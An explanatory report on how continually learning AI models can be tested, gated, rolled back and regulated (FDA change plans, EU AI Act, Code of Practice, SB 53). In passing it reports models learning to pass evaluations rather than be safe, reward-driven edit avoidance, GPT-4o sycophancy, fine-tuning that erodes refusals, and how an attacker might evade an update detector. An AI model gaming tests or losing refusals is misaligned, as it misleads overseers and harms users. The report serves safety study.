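The simplest way to find out how a learning system behaves now is to test it again. Suppose a test takes ten minutes on one machine and the operator runs it daily. One machine is enough if all users share one model, but if a million users each have their own weights, the tests take ten million minutes of machine time a day, which would keep about 6,900 machines running around the clock.

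A ten-minute test at one prompt every two seconds covers only 300 prompts. If the model gives no harmful answers, the operator can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below about 1%. A model whose rate had risen from 0.1% to 0.5% would still give no harmful answers in 22% of tests. A model that had stayed at 0.1% would give at least one harmful answer in 26% of tests, so testing a million separate models daily would raise about 260,000 alarms a day even if none had changed.

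Testing a random sample of the models takes far less computing. A sample of 3,000 a day would need about 21 machines. If a test could reliably detect a fault and found it in none of the 3,000, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the models had it. Up to 1,000 users could still have a faulty model, and the operator wouldn't know which users they were.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the same ability before the system learns something, immediately afterwards, and again after a controlled update, which it describes as stronger evidence than one score at the end of a long history. It also recommends matched runs, in which one copy keeps what it learns and another resets. If both copies get worse, the tasks have probably become harder, but if only the learning copy gets worse, the learning is probably the cause.

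### Learning from the tests

Repeated tests can change the system they are meant to measure. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez warns that a model under continuous evaluation also learns from the tests, and may learn to pass them rather than to be safe. An operator can prevent the most direct form of this by testing a copy of the weights with learning switched off and then deleting the copy.

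The system can still adapt to the tests indirectly if the operator uses the results to choose which versions to keep. Suppose 100 candidate versions all give harmful answers to 2% of requests, and the operator accepts any version that answers 100 test prompts without a harmful answer. Each version has a 13% chance of passing by luck, so about 13 will pass despite being no safer than the rest. If the operator reuses the same prompts in every round, it will gradually select for good behaviour on those prompts in particular.

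*When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical or simulated environments, describes a protocol that separates the feedback used to develop an update from the evidence used to accept it. The operator commits to a candidate update before testing it in new environments, and the learning process never receives the results of a wider audit. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to use a new set of prompts for each decision about whether to accept an update. New prompts won't help if the model has learned to recognise the style of a test, so some of them should resemble ordinary requests.

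### Simulating months of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues think it is infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update if it learns separately from each user. They propose studying how its behaviour develops in simulated use before release and using the results to forecast what will happen afterwards.

Their first tool is a sandbox that runs many copies of the system through long series of sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning to test the system's capabilities and propensities.

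For CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant in Barez's essay, evaluators might run 100 copies through 1,000 simulated sessions each and test every copy after each 50 sessions. At ten minutes each, the 2,000 tests would take one machine about two weeks, not counting the time to run the sessions. If no copy became dangerous, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of copies used this way would become dangerous. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 copies. Either figure would apply to real use only if the simulated users resembled real ones.

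The second tool is a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts how the system's behaviour will change. Its training examples come from sandbox runs, and each example pairs the system's state and next inputs with the behaviour that evaluators later measured. Suppose one user's CodeBot refuses 99% of malware requests at first, 97% after 100 sessions and 94% after 200. If the refusal rate fell below 80% by session 500 in 30% of the sandbox runs that began this way, the monitor should forecast a 30% chance of the same drop for this user's copy. The operator could then test the copy before its refusal rate fell that low.

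Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor to report its uncertainty and to flag cases that have become hard to predict or look like manipulation. They cite a statistical model by Eric Bigelow and colleagues that forecasts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context window. They don't cite a comparable forecast for weight updates.

### Two obstacles to forecasting

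A monitor can work only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies start 0.001 apart on some scale of behaviour and the difference doubles every 100 sessions, it reaches about 1 after 1,000 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 330 sessions.

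The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states it tends to settle into. In the earlier example of majority-vote training, each update favoured whichever answer started with the most votes. Evaluators who simulated only cases where the correct answer started ahead would never see the model settle on a wrong one. Users can also make a bad state harder to leave, for example by continuing to reward flattery.

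Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one pair of diverging runs can show extreme sensitivity, and one unexpected outcome can reveal another attractor. No finite number of reassuring runs can rule out either problem. An attacker can look for inputs that the sandbox missed, and the resulting behaviour may last long after those inputs end. However, they argue by analogy with other dynamical systems and don't measure how often these problems occur in language models that learn.

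Developers may be able to avoid some of the trouble by choosing a contractive update rule, which brings two copies of a model closer together when they learn from the same data. Suppose two copies of the earlier single-weight model have weights of 0.5 and 1.0. After a gradient step of size 0.1 on the same example, their weights are 1.3 and 1.4, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. With a step size of 0.3, the weights become 2.9 and 2.2, and the gap grows to 0.7. A contractive rule makes behaviour easier to predict but doesn't make it safe, because both copies could approach the same bad state. Copies that learn from different users' data will also still diverge.

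Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two further safeguards. The system could stop accumulating experience once it reaches the limit of reliable prediction, or a circuit-breaker could pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. They also warn that a system whose objective is to seek novelty may become more sensitive to small differences, while one that aims to avoid surprises may get stuck in a bad state.

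### Objections and partial versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any general-purpose learning system to avoid these obstacles, but they argue that only experiments can settle the question. They also respond to the objection that users already build agents nobody could test in advance, saying that studying how those agents develop is part of the same task.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep existing output filters for clearly harmful content, but a developer calibrates those filters on the model it released. As the model keeps learning, the filters may miss a new ability or a new kind of bad behaviour, or catch it too late. Another option is to test the system fully after each step, as researchers can in traditional work on online learning. That works when the system learns a short list of well-defined tasks, but not when it learns something different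 from every user.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built the full proposal, though several projects provide parts of it. The closest for weight updates is *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements. It compares a series of updated planners with the starting one, counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats training with a different random seed, so researchers can distinguish the effect of the order of updates from chance. A regression is far easier to define for a driving planner than for a chatbot because the planner's job is much narrower.

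*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a sequence of related problems and measures whether experience improves its performance. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) describes a system that repeatedly queries an unfamiliar database and must adapt when the database's structure changes. His listed plans for later versions include longer tasks and methods that learn by updating parameters. The benchmark accepts any learning mechanism but scores systems on improvement, so a high score gives little information about refusals.

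*SCLATE* (2026) provides infrastructure that runs such agents over many sessions, preserves their state when the computing environment restarts, and records which component made each call to the model. A full trajectory test would need similar records, realistic simulated users, and a monitor already shown to be accurate on real users.

### Penalties during training

An operator can also limit how far training moves the model in the first place. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, add a penalty to fine-tuning that grows when the training data looks dangerous. The total loss for a batch of examples is

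L = (1 − β) × task loss + β × KL penalty

The task loss rewards the model for learning the examples. The KL penalty is its KL divergence from a fixed reference model that still has its safety training. The weight β depends on a risk score s between 0 and 1:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, a batch with no apparent risk gets a β of 0.1, so the model learns with almost no restriction. A batch with the highest risk score gets a β of 0.9, so training mostly keeps the model as it is.

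The risk score can come from a language model that judges the answers, or from a probe, a small classifier applied to the reference model's internal activity before that model starts to answer. The language model can catch subtler problems than the probe but takes more computation.

The team fine-tuned five models of roughly three to eight billion weights on 300 harmful examples, going through the examples 20 times. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models then answered.

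| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1.4 | 97.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 96.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0 | 96.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 96.9 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7 | 96.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 |

The adaptive penalty kept the rates between about 2% and 9%. A constraint that did not vary with risk brought them down to 4–14%, so most of the protection came from constraining the model at all. Adapting the penalty helped the two Qwen models most. Three other published defences left rates of 59–89%.

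The method was less effective for those same Qwen models against a different attack. Their rates rose from about 4% before training to 16%, compared with 21–23% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed constraint worked better than the adaptive one (1.0% versus 3.5%).

A product that learns from its users would probably face a different problem, because most of its data looks harmless and the adaptive penalty is weakest on such data. Khattar and colleagues' experiments with everyday instructions suggest that this data can still make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goel and colleagues say their method also preserves safety on harmless data, but the figures above come from training sets that were entirely harmful.

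Each experiment was also a single fine-tuning run. Over a long series of updates, the reference model would have to remain the original one. If it were replaced after each update, many small changes could add up without incurring a large penalty. The team saves computation by storing the reference model's outputs for the whole training set in advance, which an operator can't do for conversations that haven't happened yet.

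### Separating fixed and learning parts

Barez suggests dividing a model into stable components that hold its safety behaviour and plastic components that learn. LoRA does not achieve this division, even though it keeps some weights fixed and trains others, because the model's answers depend on the sum of the two. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions that affected only safety and found none, which is another reason to doubt that developers can divide today's models this way.

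A separate frozen model that checks the answers is easier to build. Its weights don't change, so the checker in use is the same one that was tested. But its inputs change as the other model learns. If the checker catches 95% of harmful answers and the learning model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 10%, the rate that reaches users also rises a hundredfold, from 0.005% to 0.5%. The checker may also catch a smaller share if the learning model starts to produce kinds of harmful answers that weren't in the checker's training data.

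### Gates before each update

A gate tests a proposed update before it takes effect. Even a good gate can let a harmful update through eventually. Suppose 1% of updates are bad and the gate misses 1% of those. Each update then has a 0.01% chance of being bad and getting through. Over 1,000 updates, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Suppose each update independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad and still passing the tests. The chance that at least one bad update gets through is then about 10% over 1,000 updates, which take about seven months on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, and 63% over 10,000 updates. If a million users each received a separate update every day, about 100 bad updates would get through daily.

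The calculation assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent. A gate that doesn't test for a fault will miss it every time, as OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in one version of GPT-4o.

An operator can limit the total chance of a mistake over the system's whole life, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine of *SGM* (2025). Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting an update with a failure rate above 0.1%. The operator could allow a 2.5% chance of a mistake on the first update and 1.25% on the second, then halve the allowance for each later update, so the total never exceeds 5%. If each update must pass its test without a failure, the first needs about 3,700 trials, the tenth about 9,900 and the hundredth about 72,000. Shrinking the allowance more slowly could reduce the hundredth test to about 12,700 trials, but each update would still need more trials than the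 one before.

According to *SGM*, a budget can't correct for a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. An operator who restarts the budget whenever it runs low also loses the original guarantee.

A low miss rate doesn't by itself make a gate useful. A gate that rejected 99% of updates at random would miss only 1% of the bad ones, but the share of bad updates among those it accepted would be the same as before. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tests a gate on past clinical data, therefore measures the share of false improvements among accepted updates. It calculates an upper limit on that share from a locked reference set, but only after the gate has accepted or rejected the updates, so the reference results can't influence which ones get in.

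An operator also has to count the useful updates that a gate blocks. Scrivens formalizes this by requiring the gate to keep accepting improvements without limit while its total risk stays finite. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated pushing task on which Ma and Wu compared two gates using the same candidate updates. A cautious gate accepted none, and a gate with a more efficient statistical test accepted 31.6% with 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs, the system learned best when it replayed old examples during training and adopted every update. These results are evidence that gates can hold back learning, but they don't justify removing gates, because the experiment was synthetic and didn't compare safety on real robots.

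The gate also needs protection and testing. The survey describes a robot system called RegenHarness that accepts a change only if the change keeps the safety rules, passes regression checks, improves a measure chosen in advance and receives authorisation. The part that proposes updates can't weaken the rule for accepting them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) tests its checks on deliberately broken models to confirm that the checks can return a failure. To support the 1% miss rate in the example above, an operator would have to show that the gate catches all of about 300 bad updates, and those updates would have to resemble the ones the gate will meet in use.

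### Detecting a hostile update

Antonelli and colleagues built a small gate against the attacks they had studied. It compares the model's perplexity on a private set of 100 harmful answers before and after the update. A large drop means training has made those answers more likely. The gate doesn't read the user's training data.

The detector divides the average drop across the 100 answers by the standard deviation of the drops and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. An average drop of 8 with a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.8, which would trigger an alarm for Llama 3 8B (threshold 0.56) but not for the smallest Qwen model (threshold 0.91). The operator therefore has to calibrate the detector for each model.

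In tests on four models, the detector caught every hostile update and raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones. Each model was tested on only about 50 updates of each kind, so a 2% rate means one false alarm, and catching 49 out of 49 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 94%. If one request in 1,000 were hostile, a million requests would include 1,000 hostile ones, and a 2% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Two of the four models had no false alarms in the test, so the real number could be much lower.

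Antonelli and colleagues doubt that the detector would withstand an informed attacker. The detector relies on keeping the harmful answers secret, and someone who learned or guessed them could probably evade it.

The team also tested the detector only on one type of deliberately hostile update and on data they classed as harmless, such as ordinary instructions and mathematics. It's unclear whether the detector would catch a model that gradually stops refusing harmful requests because of ordinary use. Each update might stay below the threshold, so the operator of a system that keeps its updates would also need to run the comparison against the starting weights.

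### Rollback and repeated safety training

If a bad update gets through, the operator can return to a saved version but must know which one was still good. Suppose there are 1,000 saved versions and the fault appeared at one point and stayed. Testing the middle version shows which half contains the change, and repeating this on the remaining half finds it within ten tests. At ten minutes each, the search takes less than two hours. A gradual decline has no single starting point, so the operator would have to decide how much decline to accept.

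Saving the versions takes space. If each user's LoRA addition held ten million numbers at two bytes each, one copy would take 20 megabytes. Thirty copies for each of a million users would take 600 terabytes. A large company could store that much data but would have to protect it as personal data.

Restoring old weights doesn't remove the cause of a fault, so the system may learn it again if it resumes learning from the same data with the same reward. Cursor had to change its reward before Composer stopped avoiding edits. Barez proposes detailed logs of what a model learned after release, which would help an operator find the cause before restarting learning. Logs and rollback can't undo what the faulty version has already done for its users.

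Repeated safety training could counter gradual drift without discarding everything the system has learned. Developers now usually make the last changes to a model's behaviour, through safety training before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning removes this "last-mover advantage". An operator could regain it temporarily by regularly retraining the model on the desired character and refusals.

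In the single-weight example, suppose users keep supplying the input 2 with the target 3, and the operator's safety training supplies the same input with the target 0. If the two kinds of update alternate, the model's prediction soon swings between 2.5 after each user update and 0.5 after each safety update. Retraining stops the drift from growing, but it doesn't keep the model at the desired answer. A test just after retraining would overstate how well the model behaves, so the operator should also test just before retraining.

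There is little evidence that retraining fully restores the safety a model has lost. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, extra safety training reversed only part of the decline. Khattar and colleagues found that mixing harmful prompts into training reduced the gains in mathematics, so frequent safety training could keep the system from learning some of what it was supposed to learn.

### Checking the mechanism instead of the behaviour

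All these tests sample a model's answers or its output probabilities, and no sample can cover every request. Barez suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals are still there. He compares a behavioural test to a driving test, and the internal check to checking that the brakes are still connected. If researchers had identified 50 features that implement refusal, an operator could check those 50 after every batch of updates. This might also give the operator an early warning, because a mechanism could begin to fail before the model's answers change.

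Current methods for studying a model's internals describe one fixed set of weights, and Barez says researchers lack mature ways to follow a feature through a series of updates. It's also uncertain whether refusal depends on a few features that an operator could monitor.

Goel and colleagues' probe gave somewhat encouraging results. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for every family of models they tested, meaning it would give a randomly chosen harmful request a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 90% of the time. The probe reads a frozen reference model, so its readings stay valid as the other model learns, but they can't show whether the learning model still has the same mechanism.

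The probe can mislead when it is moved to the learning model, because updates can change how the model represents a request. Suppose a model represents a harmful request with two internal numbers, (1, 0), and the probe reads only the first. If updates change this to (0, 1), the probe will read 0, suggesting that the model no longer recognises the danger, although the information has only moved to the second number. The probe could also miss a real failure if the model still recognised a harmful request but no longer refused it.

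If an operator found a reliable internal signal and rejected every update that weakened it, this would favour updates that preserved the signal, including any that didn't preserve the refusals. The operator should therefore keep at least one internal check out of both training and decisions about which updates to accept, as with the private test prompts.

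## What do laws and developers' policies require when an evaluated model changes?

An operator could adopt any of these tests and limits voluntarily. Laws and developers' published policies may require a new test, but legislators and companies wrote most of these rules for products that change in distinct versions.

An assistant that all its users share is a useful example for comparing the rules. Every night, software trains the assistant's weights on the corrections users made that day, and the new weights go into service in the morning without anyone's approval. Whether the rules require a new test depends on what people use the assistant for, who runs it and how large the underlying model is.

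### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Regulators first faced this problem in medicine. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If the assistant examined photographs of moles and told patients whether to see a doctor, its manufacturer could have to make 365 submissions a year because the assistant learns every night.

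When a manufacturer first applies to sell a medical device in the US, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* describes it as a small shift at most. The FDA considers the planned changes before the device reaches the market instead of one at a time afterwards, and any change outside the agreed limits still needs the normal review.

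FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether software or a person will put it into effect. It also states whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's or patient's will change differently.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
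- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The law requires manufacturers to make a submission, though the guidance itself isn't binding. If a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. The current edition of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts.

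One recommendation addresses drift directly by having the manufacturer compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the mole assistant detects 94% of cancers at first and loses 0.1 percentage points every night, and the plan allows a loss of up to two points. Comparisons with the previous night's version would never fail, but the comparison with the original would fail on the 21st night, when the rate reaches 91.9%. If the manufacturer can't resolve a failure, it has to record it and leave the change out, so the assistant would presumably keep the previous night's weights.

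A similar rule applies to competitors' devices. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the law requires a comparison with the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Are continuous automatic updates allowed?

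The FDA's guidance covers devices whose software implements changes automatically, a process it calls "continuous learning". Updates may happen once a year or less often, or continuously as the device receives new data. The FDA commits only to considering plans for automatic changes. It recognises that automatic changes add complexity, suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of updates, and recommends that they discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

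The guidance seems to allow a plan for the mole assistant, since it gives retraining on new data from the same patients and the same type of input as an example of a suitable change. But the FDA also recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device has to keep its intended use. A general medical chatbot that learned whatever its users taught it would struggle to meet those conditions, because nobody could list the changes in advance.

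Nightly versions would also create paperwork. The labelling should describe the version in use, and a device that must carry a unique identifier needs a new one for each new version. The FDA's text doesn't specify whether every automatic update would count as a version for this purpose. If it did, the mole assistant would need 365 new identifiers a year.

It is hard to tell how widely manufacturers use the plans. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports that the FDA had approved 1,250 AI-enabled devices, but doesn't give the number with plans. Some manufacturers do use them, since the FDA says that most of the submissions with plans it has reviewed are for devices based on machine learning. Updates of any kind appear to have been rare before the guidance was final. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their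 lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. None of these figures shows whether the FDA has authorised a plan for continuous automatic learning.

Keeping a device fixed also has drawbacks. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* points out that once a hospital notices a fixed device getting worse, it has to stop using the device until an update arrives. The device may have gotten worse because patients or scanners changed, even though its weights didn't.

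A plan also depends on what the manufacturer could foresee. In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Kerstin Vokinger, Stefan Feuerriegel and Aaron Kesselheim proposed a further safeguard, which Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise as monitoring devices after approval and running standardised tests while they learn. This is practical for a device with one job. The mole assistant, for example, could be tested every month on new photographs with known diagnoses. The FDA has moved in the same direction by asking for feedback on how to monitor AI devices in real use. According to Medical Device Network, it acknowledged that existing methods can establish a device's baseline performance but aren't designed to predict its behaviour in changing conditions.

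Other regulators have taken up the idea of approving changes in advance. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that the FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator agreed on five guiding principles for plans for such changes. In Germany, the engineering association VDE complained that European practice shut continuously learning systems out of the market. Its *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* proposed an "anticipatory" assessment that would approve planned changes before they are made.

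### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the one VDE wanted. It applies to high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. For most of these uses, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself.

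Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system "and its performance" do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to cover the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

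The exception requires a provider to determine changes in performance as well as the procedure that produces them, so describing the procedure alone is probably not enough. Suppose an employer uses the nightly assistant to rank job applicants, and the assistant's provider states only that the weights will update each night from recruiters' corrections. If that statement covered every change, no result of the learning could ever require a new assessment. Under the narrower reading, the provider might also document, for example, that the assistant's shortlists will agree with an expert panel's at least 90% of the time and that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women will differ by less than three percentage points. If the difference reached four points on the 200th night, the exception would no longer cover the change. The assistant would then need a new assessment if the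 larger gap affected its compliance.

The Act sets no interval for checking whether this has happened. Article 72 requires providers to monitor a high-risk system's compliance throughout its lifetime, and Article 20 requires them to take corrective action immediately once they have reason to think it no longer complies. A provider that measured the gap every month could discover the problem almost a month late. The Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how precisely a provider must specify the permitted changes.

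A system that learns from users can create feedback loops, in which its outputs influence its later inputs. Under Article 15(4), providers must eliminate biased feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, and must address any that remain with suitable measures. If the assistant ranks graduates of one college too low, recruiters seldom interview them and so seldom have a reason to correct the ranking. The next night's training data then seem to confirm it. Article 15(4) governs the system's design and doesn't require a test after each update.

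These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Systems on the market before the duties start are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. It's unclear whether months of learning would count as a change of design if the update rule stayed the same.

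### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general assistant isn't high-risk just because somebody could use it to rank applicants. Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate duties to the general-purpose models behind such products. These duties are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they meet the duties by following the Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

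Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the remaining risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the Code's safety chapter requires the signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. One listed example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (the tools and permissions it has), including through further post-training. Other examples are serious incidents and developments that make the earlier evaluations a poor guide to real use.

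Gradual learning could meet this condition, depending on which earlier version the model is compared with. Suppose the assistant's score on a test of hacking skills rises by 0.2 percentage points a night. No single update would look material, but after 100 nights the score would be 20 points higher. The Code refers to the justification in the Model Report, so the natural comparison is with the model described there. On that reading, the signatory would need to update the report at some point during those 100 nights. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "material", so two developers could decide to update their reports on very different nights.

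The deadline depends on whether the change is "deliberate", a term that is also ambiguous. For a deliberate change to a model, the signatory must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it has a reasonable time after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. The developer of the nightly assistant deliberately runs the training job but doesn't choose what the model learns from it. The Code doesn't settle whether the deliberate change is the decision to switch on nightly learning or each update that follows. The first reading would require one full assessment before launch, while the second would require an assessment of any material update before the morning.

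The Code does, however, require signatories to send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. An exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, but a developer could hardly claim that for a model trained every night without testing it again. Such a model could still be updated about 180 times between reports. During that time, the Code expects lighter tests at trigger points that the developer sets, which can be based on time or on the amount of training. A developer could choose to run them every week.

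The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. If a provider updated a model's weights every night, each update would therefore be a later stage of the same model. This avoids a separate notification for each update, but it also removes the clearest occasion for a new evaluation.

### California's SB 53

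California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments in that report.

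SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer decides when a modification is large enough to need a new report. The developer has to follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law therefore wouldn't directly require a new test of the nightly assistant on any particular date. If the developer's framework counted a ten-point rise on a hacking test since the last report as substantial, the assistant in the earlier example would reach that limit after 50 nights. If the framework compared each version only with the previous one, the assistant might never count as substantially modified. Both rules could satisfy the statute's wording, but the second would defeat its purpose.

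Training after release also counts towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a model starts at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and each nightly update uses 10²². A hundred updates would bring the total to exactly 10²⁶, and the 101st would push it over the threshold, making the model a frontier model. Users would notice no difference, and it is unclear whether the developer would have to report a "new" frontier model that had been in service for months.

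In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez argues that there is no natural point at which a model becomes a new version, whether after a million interactions or ten million, and that current governance frameworks assume a line between development and deployment. His description of the frameworks fits SB 53 fairly well, but it fits the FDA's plans and Article 43(4) less well, since both refer explicitly to systems that keep learning. These two exceptions work best when the system has a narrow purpose and a measurable standard of performance.

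### Developers' own triggers

SB 53 leaves much of the decision about when to re-evaluate a changed model to developers' policies. The three largest laboratories' policies use different triggers, and each company can change its own policy.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds further analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. A Risk Report would presumably need recent test results, so the schedule would eventually require retesting the nightly assistant. The October 2024 version suited gradual learning better because it required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, even if no single step was large.

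The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning. Switching on nightly learning would fit that description well, so the case for a new evaluation is good before the first update, but weaker for each update after that. The framework also lists incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI would have to measure the model's capability to discover such an increase.

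The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance. As with the Code of Practice, a series of small improvements would meet this condition only if the company compared the latest weights with those it last assessed.

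All three policies focus mainly on what a model can do. If users' corrections gradually taught the assistant to stop refusing dangerous requests, its capability scores could stay the same and none of the policies' main triggers would clearly apply. The companies also test their safeguards, and a failure might prompt a review. But only the Code of Practice explicitly lists a change in propensities as a reason to update the risk assessment.

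Barez suggests that developers report a "validity horizon" with each evaluation, which is how long its results can be relied on. For the nightly assistant, the developer might report that the results hold for 30 updates. None of the rules above requires a validity horizon. Barez also notes that auditors would need continuing access to the weights, the training data and the update process, whereas a one-off audit needs only a single copy of the model.

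### Which rule would require a new test?

The table applies each regime to the nightly assistant. Where a regime's text is ambiguous, the table uses the reading that compares the current weights with the last version assessed.

| The assistant's situation | What would require a new test | When |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device with an authorised plan | The plan's modification protocol | Before each update takes effect |
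| US medical device without a plan | The duty to make a new submission | Before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| EU high-risk use, such as recruitment | Article 43(4) | From December 2027, once unplanned changes affect compliance or the intended purpose |
| Systemic-risk model whose developer signed the Code | Measure 7.6 | Before a material deliberate change, or within a reasonable time of discovering another material change; at least every six months for the most capable models |
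| Frontier model of a large developer in California | The developer's own framework, which SB 53 makes enforceable | When the framework counts the model as substantially modified |
| Any other general assistant | None of these rules | No fixed date |

The last row probably covers many products. A small company could fine-tune an open model every night on its customers' corrections and stay below every computing threshold. If it sold the result as a general writing assistant, it would also stay outside the medical and high-risk categories. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, unless the model has systemic risk, the main relevant duty is to keep its technical documentation up to date, including the results of any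 evaluations. Under these rules, the company could train the assistant for years without having to repeat a safety test.
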